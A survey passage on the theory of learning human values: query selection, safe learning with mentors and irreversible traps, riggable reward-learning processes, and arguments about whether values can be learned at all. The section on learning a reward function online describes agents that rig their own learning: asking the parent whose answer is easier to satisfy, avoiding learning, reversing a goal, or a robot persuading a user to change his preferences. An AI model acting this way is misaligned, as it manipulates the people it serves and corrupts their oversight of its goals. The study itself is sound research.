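The factor $N^2$ comes from the requirement that every pair of people agree. A robot that serves 1,000 people may need to know only what each of them expects. If each person sends it 100 scores, rounded to the nearest percentage point, the total is about 700,000 bits. The robot can learn what people think without persuading anyone, though it would still have to decide what to do when their scores conflict.

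It is also unclear how much of the model concerns values. Each objective $f_j$ is the same function for every agent, and the agents disagree only about what score to expect. Two people who knew everything about a dessert but still disagreed about how good it was would fit the model only if each had a separate objective. Nayebi's bound is a good reason to keep a list of separate objectives short, but it doesn't show that human values form a long list.

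### Choosing the questions

A bound on the number of questions doesn't tell a robot what to ask. One of the oldest general methods, from 1994, is to ask about any case on which the remaining candidate rules disagree. This can be very wasteful, as in this example adapted from Price and Zhou. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules and 1,034 desserts. Under each rule, the man likes one of the first 1,024 desserts, a different one for each rule. Each combination of likes and dislikes among the last ten desserts matches exactly one rule. The rules disagree about every dessert, so the method could start with any of them. Ten questions about the last ten desserts identify the right rule, but a question about any other dessert usually eliminates only one rule.

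A better method gives each rule a weight and asks about the case on which the weighted rules are most evenly divided. Price and Zhou adapt this to noisy answers by having the robot reduce a rule's weight when it conflicts with an answer, instead of discarding the rule. The robot also picks at random among many informative questions, because an adversary who could corrupt only a few answers would target the questions the robot was certain to ask. If the allowed error is large enough compared with the noise, the number of questions is within a factor of about $\log N$ of the best possible, where $N$ is a cover number. Closing that gap is computationally hard in general.

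For reward functions, the robot also has to consider what it will use the answer for. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to measure how much the remaining ambiguity matters. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of reward functions that fit all the feedback so far, and $L(r, x)$ the loss from choosing $x$ if the true reward function is $r$. They define the uninformativeness of the feedback as

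$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal R} L(r, x),$$

the smallest loss that the robot can guarantee. Skalse and colleagues had asked only whether ambiguity is harmless, whereas this number tells the robot how harmful it could be.

Lazzati and Metelli use the bound on the robot's loss to choose actions, but a robot could also use it to choose questions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the man has said that he likes cake at least as much as fruit, and the shop has only fruit and yoghurt left. The robot's best option is to toss a coin, which guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.5. If it asks him to compare fruit with yoghurt, the bound drops to 0 whatever he answers. If it asks him to compare cake with yoghurt and he prefers cake, the robot still doesn't know whether to buy fruit or yoghurt, and the bound stays at 0.5. Both questions can provide up to one bit of information, but only the first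 is sure to lower the bound.

### Questions about what earlier lessons missed

A more common approach is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain. If $w$ stands for the weights in a person's reward function, $Q$ for a question and $q$ for the answer, the gain is

$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(w \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_q\,[H(w \mid q, Q)],$$

where $H$ measures the robot's uncertainty in bits. The best questions are ones whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give reliably. If the man would answer by tossing a coin, the robot can't predict his answer either, but the gain is zero.

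This works badly if the robot starts out confidently wrong, because it won't ask about things it thinks it already knows. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that start from human demonstrations. A person who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may concentrate on keeping it upright and think little about how close it passes to people. The robot may then conclude that distance to people doesn't matter, and use its first questions to correct the mistake.

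Merker and colleagues use an earlier method to detect which features the person neglected. The robot then discards what it inferred about those features, keeps what it learned about the others, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. As a result, the questions with the highest information gain are mostly about the neglected features. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on when answering.

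In simulations with a robot arm, the researchers measured the true reward of the movements that the robot ranked highest. Across 20 set-ups, their method did 13.0% better on average than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. They attribute much of the improvement to discarding the misleading evidence. If so, side-information about where the demonstrations were unreliable made the questions more useful.

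In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, telling people what to focus on helped at first, but performance then declined because answers about one feature alone don't show how to balance it against the rest. In a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task, both the corrected starting point and the explanations significantly improved the learned rewards, and each made the other more effective. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although participants didn't significantly prefer them.

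The study tests communication more than value discovery. Merker and colleagues told the participants what the robot should care about, such as staying away from the laptop, and gave the robot a correct list of the neglected features. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features listed in advance. They acknowledge that errors in detecting neglected features would carry over into the robot's starting beliefs, and leave larger sets of features to future work.

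In their model, an answer gives the robot no information about the reward if the person attends only to certain features and the two options have the same values for those features. A more attentive person or a different pair of options would fix this. But no choice of questions helps if every available question gets the same answer in both worlds.

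## When learning can do harm or change the answer

When we count questions, we assume that the robot can make up for a wrong guess later and that the man will give the same answer whether or not the robot tries to sway him. Both assumptions can fail. One dessert could make him so ill that no later purchase helps, and a leading question could change what he says he wants.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

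*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a two-world example of irreparable mistakes. In one world, an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a state, which Kosoy calls a trap, where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. In the other world, the effects of a and b are swapped. The agent has no evidence before its first action, so over 1,000 steps the best it can guarantee is an average loss of about 500. It learns from that first action which world it is in, but if it chose wrongly, it can't use the knowledge to undo the mistake.

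Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent returns to its starting point at regular intervals. A subtler approach compares the agent only with what it could still have achieved after its earlier mistakes, so an agent already in a trap loses nothing more. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for this standard eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

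### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner with a mentor. In each round $t$, the learner sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The chance of avoiding one throughout is the product

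$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

Small losses matter much more when payoffs are multiplied than when they are averaged. If every payoff is 0.999, the average loss is only 0.001 a round, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds is 37%, and for 10,000 rounds it is about 0.005%. Plaut and colleagues therefore want both the total regret, rather than the average, and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

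Suppose the man now has a medical condition. The robot regularly takes a blood reading between 0 and 1 and either gives him a pill or withholds it. The wrong choice carries a small risk of killing him. The mentor is his doctor, whose policy is $\pi^m$. To apply what the doctor did at one reading to another, the robot relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

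With $L = 1$, copying what the doctor did at a reading 0.01 away adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is too weak on its own. Any learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, the highest possible value. In that worst case, the robot almost certainly kills the man, whom the doctor would certainly have kept alive.

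To construct that case, they divide the range of readings into many equal sections and choose at random whether giving or withholding the pill is right in each. The right action is always safe. The wrong action is also safe at the edges of a section, but its danger rises towards the middle as steeply as local generalisation allows. Since both actions are safe at every edge, knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the robot infer the right action in the next, so it has to ask about each section separately.

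Suppose $L = 1$, there are 10,000 sections and a million readings, and the robot asks 1,000 questions. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of killing the man. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, and the robot can only guess in those, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. The chance that the man survives all these mistakes is about 0.001%.

The number of sections must be chosen to suit the learner. With as many sections as readings, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even a robot that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With only as many sections as questions, the robot could ask about every one. But whenever questions become rare, there is a number in between at which the robot can neither ask about every section nor rely on its wrong actions carrying little risk. The result holds even if the robot knows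 $L$ and every future reading in advance.

The construction relies on a doctor who might follow any pattern. The VC dimension of the set of possible policies grows without limit as the number of sections increases.

### When the mentor's policy has structure

A real doctor is more likely to give the pill above some reading and withhold it below. This rule is a threshold, like the man's sugar limit, and the class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1. Plaut and colleagues prove that total regret and the rate of asking both approach zero if the robot knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and if one of two further conditions also holds.

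The theorem requires one of two conditions. The first is that the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth, meaning that no range of readings comes up more than $1/\sigma$ times as often as it would if readings were evenly spread. The second is that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the inputs can force on the best possible learner. A doctor's cut-off doesn't meet the second condition, because the opponent can always pick another reading from the gap where the robot is still unsure, so for cut-offs the theorem needs smooth inputs.

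The robot gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the doctor at random moments, and updates the weights with her answers. Before acting on a policy drawn from the list, it checks whether the doctor has shown it the same action at a nearby reading. If she hasn't, it asks her. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the check limits the danger of each one. With one blood reading and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof allows about 100 mistakes with a risk of about 1 in 10,000 each, for a total risk of about 1%.

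The robot asks about 100,000 questions to achieve this. If it could choose the readings and mistakes did no lasting harm, it could find a cut-off to within one part in a million with 20 questions. With $n$ measurements instead of one, regret is on the order of $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is on the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For ten measurements and a million rounds, these come to about 0.5 and 720,000, so the guarantee is of little use unless the robot runs for far longer.

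Local generalisation is also essential. Without it, any departure from what the doctor would do might be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that the robot then fails even with a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

### Actions with lasting effects

The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also obtain high reward in a world that is never reset and where its actions have lasting effects. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can, under similar assumptions. They compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have obtained from the same starting point. If the learner falls into a trap on the first day, the comparison therefore includes all the reward it misses afterwards.

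Their proof splits this regret into the part that comes from the robot getting into worse situations than the mentor would and the part that comes from acting worse than the mentor would in the situations it is in. If a learner's regret for catastrophe, summed over rounds, is at most $\rho$ in every case the assumptions allow, its regret over a whole life is at most $(T+1)\rho$. Since $\rho$ approaches zero, so does the average regret per step.

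Progress is slow in this setting too. Regret and the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of measurements. Over a million steps, that means asking about 3% of the time with one measurement, 18% with three and 53% with ten. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. For example, if the risk of cancer jumped once a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 mm, the measure would have to treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. The researchers compare having such a measure to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, which remains a major open problem.

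Both papers measure the robot against the mentor's behaviour, so the robot never has to find out what is good for the man. This avoids the identification problem without solving it. If the mentor is the man himself and he lives in world B, where he values his health but can't resist cake, the robot learns to bring him cake every night and has no regret by this measure.

### An advisor who is only sometimes right

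Kosoy proves a guarantee for a robot that may end up doing better than its human advisor. The robot can delegate any decision to the advisor and watch what happens. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$, but may otherwise perform badly.

The robot starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the robot delegates to the advisor. It drops hypotheses as they become improbable.

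Suppose there are two pills, one red and one blue. One relieves the man's symptoms for a day and the other kills him, and the robot doesn't know which is which. The advisor gives the right pill on 10% of days and no pill on the others. The robot delegates until it sees the advisor give a pill, which takes ten days on average. From then on, it gives that pill every day and does much better than the advisor.

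If the robot plans over about $H$ steps, its average regret is at most on the order of $H^{-1/4}$, and it delegates at most on the order of $H^{1/4}$ times. For a million steps, those terms are about 0.03 and 32. But both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses $N$, roughly as $N^{1.5}$. With 100 hypotheses, this multiplies each bound by 1,000, and guaranteeing an average regret of 1% would take about $10^{20}$ steps, even ignoring the remaining factors. These are only upper bounds, so the robot may do far better in practice, and Kosoy expects that other kinds of bound are possible.

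The hypotheses in Kosoy's theorem differ in how the world and the advisor behave, but they all share one reward function. Her robot therefore already knows what counts as a good result, which is why it can outdo its advisor. The robots in the mentor papers don't know this, so they can only aim to match the mentor. Neither approach covers a robot that has to learn a person's values safely and then serve them better than that person does.

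Traps also make planning harder to compute. Kosoy's later agenda, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), notes that even approximating the best plan is NP-hard when there may be traps, so theorists don't expect a fast method that works in every case. This is true even with a few deterministic hypotheses. One proposal in the agenda is for the robot to start with actions known to be safe and explore only those, in the hope of discovering more safe actions. The robot would then aim to match the best policy it could build from the safe actions it finds this way. A robot that considers many kinds of world possible could at best discover new safe actions approximately.

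### With nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round, the robot either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. The robot learns nothing when it abstains. The policy earns at most 1, but its losses have no limit. Its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between situations.

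They prove that a robot that always tries the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret if the average distance of situations from the familiar one is infinite. Caution helps unless every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose $L = 1$ and all 1,000 situations are at a distance of 1,000. In one possible world, the policy always earns 1, so the robot loses 1,000 if it never tries it. In another, it loses 999 from a single try. The robot has no evidence about which world it is in until it tries the policy, so it can't guarantee an expected loss below about 500.

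If situations are instead independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average regret of their cautious algorithm goes to zero. The algorithm tries the policy only in situations that are close enough to familiar ones and where it has no evidence of harm. The guarantee is most useful when a few numbers can describe a situation, because the bound grows exponentially with how many are needed.

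### A learner that gains from the answer

The mentors in these theorems follow a fixed policy, so the robot cannot change their advice, but it could sway real people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it.

They define a learning process $\rho$ as a rule that gives each reward function $R$ a probability, based on the complete history $h$ of what the agent did and saw. The agent knows the rule and chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

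$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R(h).$$

Each history gets its score from the reward function the agent learned in that same history. The agent can therefore raise its expected score either by getting better results or by learning a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It asks its mother, because that leads to a score of 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, which applies under both reward functions:

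| The child asks | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| its mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| its father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is now better by 1 point under either reward function. The child still asks the mother, because it will score 9 as a banker if it asks her but only 1 as a doctor if it asks the father. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

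The shopping robot would have a similar incentive if its goal were to buy whatever the man says at the end of the month that he likes best. Suppose he prefers fresh fish, which the shop has on 10 days in 30, but the robot could persuade him to prefer tinned soup, which is always in stock. If the robot gets one point for each day it brings home his favourite, it scores 10 if he still prefers fish at the end of the month and 30 if he has come to prefer soup. It therefore gains 20 points by persuading him, whether or not the change benefits him.

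### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. It is unriggable if, from any point in the history $h_m$, the average

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. A learner that treats answers purely as evidence has this property. If it could predict that a question would push its beliefs in a particular direction, it would have adjusted them already. The child's process is riggable, because the average is the banker's reward function if it asks its mother and the doctor's if it asks its father.

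A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, so that the agent can discover it but not affect it:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The child's process would be uninfluenceable if its parents always agreed and the child didn't know what they thought, since asking either one would reveal the same fact. If each parent is instead equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child determines its career by choosing whom to ask.

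Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to try to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal, so that it gets its reward if its opponent wins. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses its goal because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

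Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has the same average as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This is only limited reassurance, because the uninfluenceable process can still assign a reward function that nobody recommended. For the child with independent parents, one such uninfluenceable process assigns $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ if both parents would say "banker", where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker's and doctor's reward functions. The child would then partly want to fail as a doctor.

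### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by replacing the answer the agent gets with the answer it would have got by following some default policy. For example, people could tell an agent to maximise whatever reward they would have written on a piece of paper in an hour's time if they had not switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from this about what they would have written.

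They tested this on a small grid. Money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1. Until it asked someone, the agent gave both goals equal weight. The default was to ask the mother, and the researchers treated her answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its score by its own standard | Its true reward | True reward with the default |
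|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | ask the mother, though it knew her answer, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | ask nobody and go for the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| either answer, independently | ask the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| the same answer, but unknown | ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row shows an agent that avoids learning. It could predict that either parent would say "doctor", but as long as it didn't ask, it could keep giving half its weight to the banker's goal.

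The default policy removes the agent's reason to manipulate the answer, but the agent needs enough evidence to work out what would have happened under that policy. Designers also have to define the process rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues say the process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers who want to rule out rigging may therefore have to give up the chance to correct their mistakes later.

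A default can also exclude changes that the man would welcome. If the robot tells him that his nightly cake is making him ill, and he then asks for fruit, a rule based on what he would have said without the robot ignores his request, because he made it only in response to the warning. Deciding which influences on a person should count requires another normative assumption, which the definition of an uninfluenceable process doesn't supply. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

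## Why a general impossibility theorem is hard to prove

The theorems so far rule out learning under particular conditions, such as a single source of evidence or a limit on how wrong people's answers may be. Nobody has proved a general theorem that no machine can learn what people value well enough to act on it, whatever realistic help it gets and whatever questions it asks. Learning theorists have had to give up pessimistic claims before, including the conjecture about unlabelled data and the early view that active learning rarely beats passive learning.

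### The pessimist's theorem

Let $h$ be a person and $V(h)$ the reward function that represents what that person values. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of people the theorem covers and $\mathcal S$ the list of realistic kinds of side-information. The learner may ask any question, and $\Delta$ is a loss too large to accept. The pessimist wants to prove that

$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal H}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(\mathsf{ALG}, S, V(h))\big] \ge \Delta$$

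for every learner $\mathsf{ALG}$ and every $S$ in $\mathcal S$.

Whether this claim is true depends on what $V$, $\mathcal S$ and $\mathcal H$ are. If $\mathcal S$ is empty and $\mathcal H$ contains every conceivable person, the claim follows from the result that Armstrong and Mindermann adopted from Everitt and colleagues. If $\mathcal S$ includes a complete and truthful list of the man's preferences, the claim is false. The interesting versions lie between these, and the pessimist has to defend the choice of $V$, $\mathcal S$ and $\mathcal H$.

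### A claimed proof

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims a result of this general kind: nobody can completely specify harm for an AI system. Young writes $O$ for the truth about which situations are harmful and $I$ for the information in the system's specification. The entropy $H(O)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a situation is harmful. The mutual information $I(O;I)$ is the part of that uncertainty that the specification removes. Young's central theorem is

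$$I(O;I) < H(O).$$

In the proof sketch, the truth about harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. This contradicts the idea of a perfect specification, which would determine that truth completely.

The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. Suppose half the desserts in the shop contain peanuts, and a dessert can harm the man only by setting off his peanut allergy. Then $H(O)$ is 1 bit. A robot with a list of ingredients and the rule "peanuts are harmful" has that full bit of information, even though its rule is stored separately from the allergy in the man's body.

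Young also argues that harm is ambiguous. A doctor who can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries may find that "minimise harm" doesn't determine whom to treat. The claim is plausible, but it is a premise about harm and doesn't follow from harm being external. It also creates a difficulty for the theorem, because if there is no fact about which choice does less harm, the specification isn't leaving out such a fact.

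Even if the inequality always held, the pessimist couldn't derive a value for $\Delta$ from it. A specification missing a thousandth of a bit satisfies the inequality, as does one missing everything, and the number of missing bits doesn't determine the amount of regret.

### What is there to learn?

Proving that nobody can learn $V(h)$ requires a definition of $V$. Armstrong and Mindermann faced this difficulty with their conjecture that reasonable explanations of a person are more complex than bad ones. They remarked that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the problem of learning values, because an algorithm could then search for the explanation that best fits the definition.

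A definition precise enough for the pessimist's proof might therefore be precise enough to give to the robot, though the robot might still be unable to compute or observe what it defines. Kolmogorov complexity, for example, has an exact definition, but no program can compute it in general. "What the man would want after thinking about it for a thousand years" is also fairly definite, but no robot can observe it. The pessimist could prove that nobody can learn values in this sense, and an optimist would reply that a robot doing the shopping should aim at something else.

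The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, needs a mathematical definition of how good a model's outputs are. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one ARC researcher's personal view, asks for a well-defined function that scores this, even if it is slow and impractical. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and observes that no concise set of mathematical rules has captured morality well.

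### Covering every definition at once

The pessimist can't avoid choosing a definition by proving the theorem for every candidate $V$, because without further conditions that version is false. For example, one candidate is "whatever the man says in the morning", which a robot can learn by listening. Proving the theorem for just one candidate would be too easy, because the pessimist could pick a $V$ that depends on a coin inside a sealed box. So the pessimist needs conditions that exclude bad candidates without naming the right one.

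Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about group decisions works like this. Suppose three friends rank desserts as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | cake | fruit | yoghurt |
| Ben | fruit | yoghurt | cake |
| Cara | yoghurt | cake | fruit |

A group of three people can prefer cake to fruit, fruit to yoghurt, and yoghurt to cake, each by two votes to one, so majority voting doesn't always produce a ranking. Arrow proved that every other rule for ranking three or more options also violates at least one of a few conditions, including that no single person dictates the result and that the group's ranking of two options doesn't depend on how people rank a third.

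*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) relates this to the reward models used for language models, since scoring each response amounts to producing a group ranking. It also proves that no reward model can exactly represent preferences that contain a cycle, and that any cycle contains a cycle of three.

Arrow listed conditions for a group ranking without having to say which ranking was right, and a pessimist could try to do the same for values. For example, a person can be mistaken about what is good for him, and his values don't change merely because somebody asks the questions in a different order. Some such conditions may well conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which the order of questions did change how people assessed their own values, so a definition based on self-assessment would have to say which order counts.

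But if the pessimist proved that no $V$ satisfies all the conditions, that would show that people have no values in the required sense, not that they have values which machines can't learn.

Another condition is that two people who are physically alike in every respect, including their histories and surroundings, have the same values. This works against the pessimist because it makes $V$ a function of physical facts, so a robot that knew the function and all the facts could in principle work out a person's values. The pessimist then has to claim that the robot can't get some of the facts or can't be given the function, and both are limits on side-information. Without the condition, two identical people in identical worlds could want different things, and many people would doubt that $V$ described values at all.

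### If there is no true answer

Armstrong's essay *Learning values, or defining them?* compares two questions. One is whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars. The other is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal Diego Maradona scored with his hand. We think the teapot question has a definite answer even if nobody ever finds it. But we already know everything relevant about the match, so who "properly" won depends on what we mean by winning.

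Armstrong argues that most procedures for learning human values are really proposals for defining them. Researchers who assume a true reward function exists will try to make their procedure converge on it, when they should ask whether the procedure is a good definition.

His point also applies to the pessimist. If there is no true reward function, we have nothing to measure regret against, so the pessimist's inequality is neither true nor false until someone supplies a definition.

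The lack of a true answer may not rule out acceptable behaviour. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both want the last cookie. Bob says eating it would give him 3.5 units of happiness and Alice says 1, but their units may differ, so the numbers don't establish who would enjoy it more. They settle the matter anyway, perhaps because Bob is in a generous mood, and nobody objects. The essay draws on work by Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, who treat such outcomes as conventions and offer a way to predict them. A machine could aim to learn the convention. The essay concludes that alignment still seems possible, because people behave acceptably without a ground truth and have presumably learned to do so. This is more a hope than a demonstration. Some conventions are also bad. If Alice always gives way because she fears Bob, a machine that learned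 their convention would give Bob the cookie.

Even if there is a true answer, a theorem about one part of it may not extend to the rest. De Font-Reaulx points out that a single utility function can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated and values not having flu, but not that she wants the vaccine because she doesn't want flu. He also distinguishes her preferences from the reward function that helped produce them, and argues that inverse reinforcement learning finds only the preferences. A proof that nobody can recover the reward function therefore wouldn't show that a robot can't learn which outcomes she prefers.

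### Help that contains the answer

The pessimist must also limit side-information, because some of it contains the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) faced the same problem in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Its goal there is to estimate a neural network's average output from a written explanation of the network's structure, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs. In the first version of this goal, the explanation could simply state the average, so ARC gave the network a second input, called a context, and judged the estimates over randomly chosen contexts. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's parameters, so in general it has no room for the answer in every context.

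A pessimist could borrow this idea, limit the robot's side-information to 20 bits and test the robot on foods chosen at random from, say, 300. If the man's likes and dislikes were as patternless as coin tosses, no 20-bit message could let the robot judge more than about 65% of the foods correctly on average. But if his tastes follow one of a million rules that the robot already knows, 20 bits are enough to identify the rule, and the robot judges all 300 correctly. So the limit supports the pessimist only if values have little structure that the robot knows in advance, which the optimist disputes.

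The pessimist could instead restrict where the side-information comes from or how far the robot can trust it:

| Limit on side-information | What follows | What an optimist can deny |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed number of bits | the robot fails if a person's values take many more bits to describe, given what it already knows | that values have so little known structure |
| only records of human behaviour | behaviour fits every reward function | that designers may not add assumptions of their own |
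| any source may be wrong in any way | regret can be at least half the maximum | that no source is reliable to any known degree |

The pessimist might answer that the designers' assumptions are also human behaviour, which the robot would have to interpret too. But the same argument would prevent the man's sister from learning what he values. Either she knows something about his values, and realistic help exists, or nobody knows anything about anyone's values, and the pessimist can't identify any case where the robot got them wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann take the first view, and hope that a machine with a few minimal assumptions about people could infer the rest from enough data.

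Asking again can correct people's independent errors but not the ones they share. A realistic limit on trust would therefore have to account for how strongly people's errors are correlated, which has to be measured by experiment.

### Conceivable people and actual ones

A worst-case theorem over $\mathcal H$ guarantees only that the robot fails at least one person in $\mathcal H$. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, $\mathcal H$ includes a hypothetical man who wants to ruin his health but almost never manages to. The theorem would still hold if the robot served everyone alive perfectly and failed only this man.

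The pessimist could restrict $\mathcal H$ to actual people, but there are too few people for a counting argument to work. The world has a little over 8 billion people, and 33 yes-or-no answers have about 8.6 billion combinations, enough to give each person a different one. If the robot had a list of everyone's values, it could find the man's entry with 33 well-chosen questions. Nobody has such a list, but that is a fact about the world, and no mathematical argument rules out a substitute, such as a good theory of psychology.

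A two-world argument would need two actual people with different values who would produce the same evidence through every realistic channel. To show that their values differ, the pessimist would need evidence that distinguishes them, and the robot could usually use it too. The exception is evidence that comes too late or is too hard to collect. For instance, only one of them might regret his diet at 80. The pessimist can argue that such pairs probably exist, but it is hard to see how anyone could find one in time to test the robot on it.

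The way people answer questions isn't fixed either. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether designers can influence people to express their preferences in a way that better fits the model a learning algorithm assumes. To the extent that this works, a theorem about how untrained people answer doesn't apply to people the designers have trained.

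### When nobody can compute the answer

A pessimist could argue that even if the evidence determines what a person values, no feasible computation can infer those values from it. Theorists have studied this possibility for classes of rules unrelated to values, and their results depend on which questions the learner may ask.

Suppose that whether the man enjoys tonight's dessert depends on what he ate on earlier evenings. For example, he may enjoy cake unless he had it the night before. A finite automaton, which is a simple machine with a limited number of states, can represent such a rule. Each dessert can change the machine's state, and the state after tonight's dessert determines whether he enjoys it. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that no fast method can learn all such machines from random examples, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

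Dana Angluin had found in 1987 that questions make the problem easy. Her learner can ask for the verdict on any sequence of desserts. It can also propose a complete rule, and it then receives a counterexample if the rule is wrong. It works as follows:

1. The learner treats two histories as leading to the same state until it finds some continuation that gets different verdicts after each of them.
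2. Whenever it finds such a continuation, it adds a state.
3. When it finds no more differences, it proposes the machine it has built.
4. Each counterexample reveals at least one missing state, and the learner goes back to the first step.

The robot therefore makes at most $n-1$ wrong proposals when learning a machine with $n$ states. There are about $10^{23}$ ways to connect and label ten states with two desserts, but 5,700 questions about particular sequences are always enough if no counterexample is longer than 20 evenings. The man couldn't check a complete rule, but the robot can test its proposal on random sequences if it only needs to be right about typical ones.

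Other classes remain hard even with questions. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved in 1995 that no fast learner can predict the outputs of every logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not", even if it can ask about any case. The same holds for rules that require several finite automata to accept the same input. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The random examples carry valid signatures and their labels follow a hidden rule, while anything without a valid signature gets the label "no". The learner can't forge a signature, so any new case it asks about gets the label "no", and it learns nothing about the hidden rule.

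These proofs also assume that some problem behind modern encryption, such as factoring certain large numbers, has no fast solution. The pessimist would need a similar assumption. If P equals NP, a computer could quickly find the solution to any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A robot could then quickly find a rule that fits all its data, provided that some short rule that is quick to apply does fit. So if values follow such a rule and the robot has enough examples, an unconditional proof that values are hard to learn would also prove that P differs from NP, which is still an open problem.

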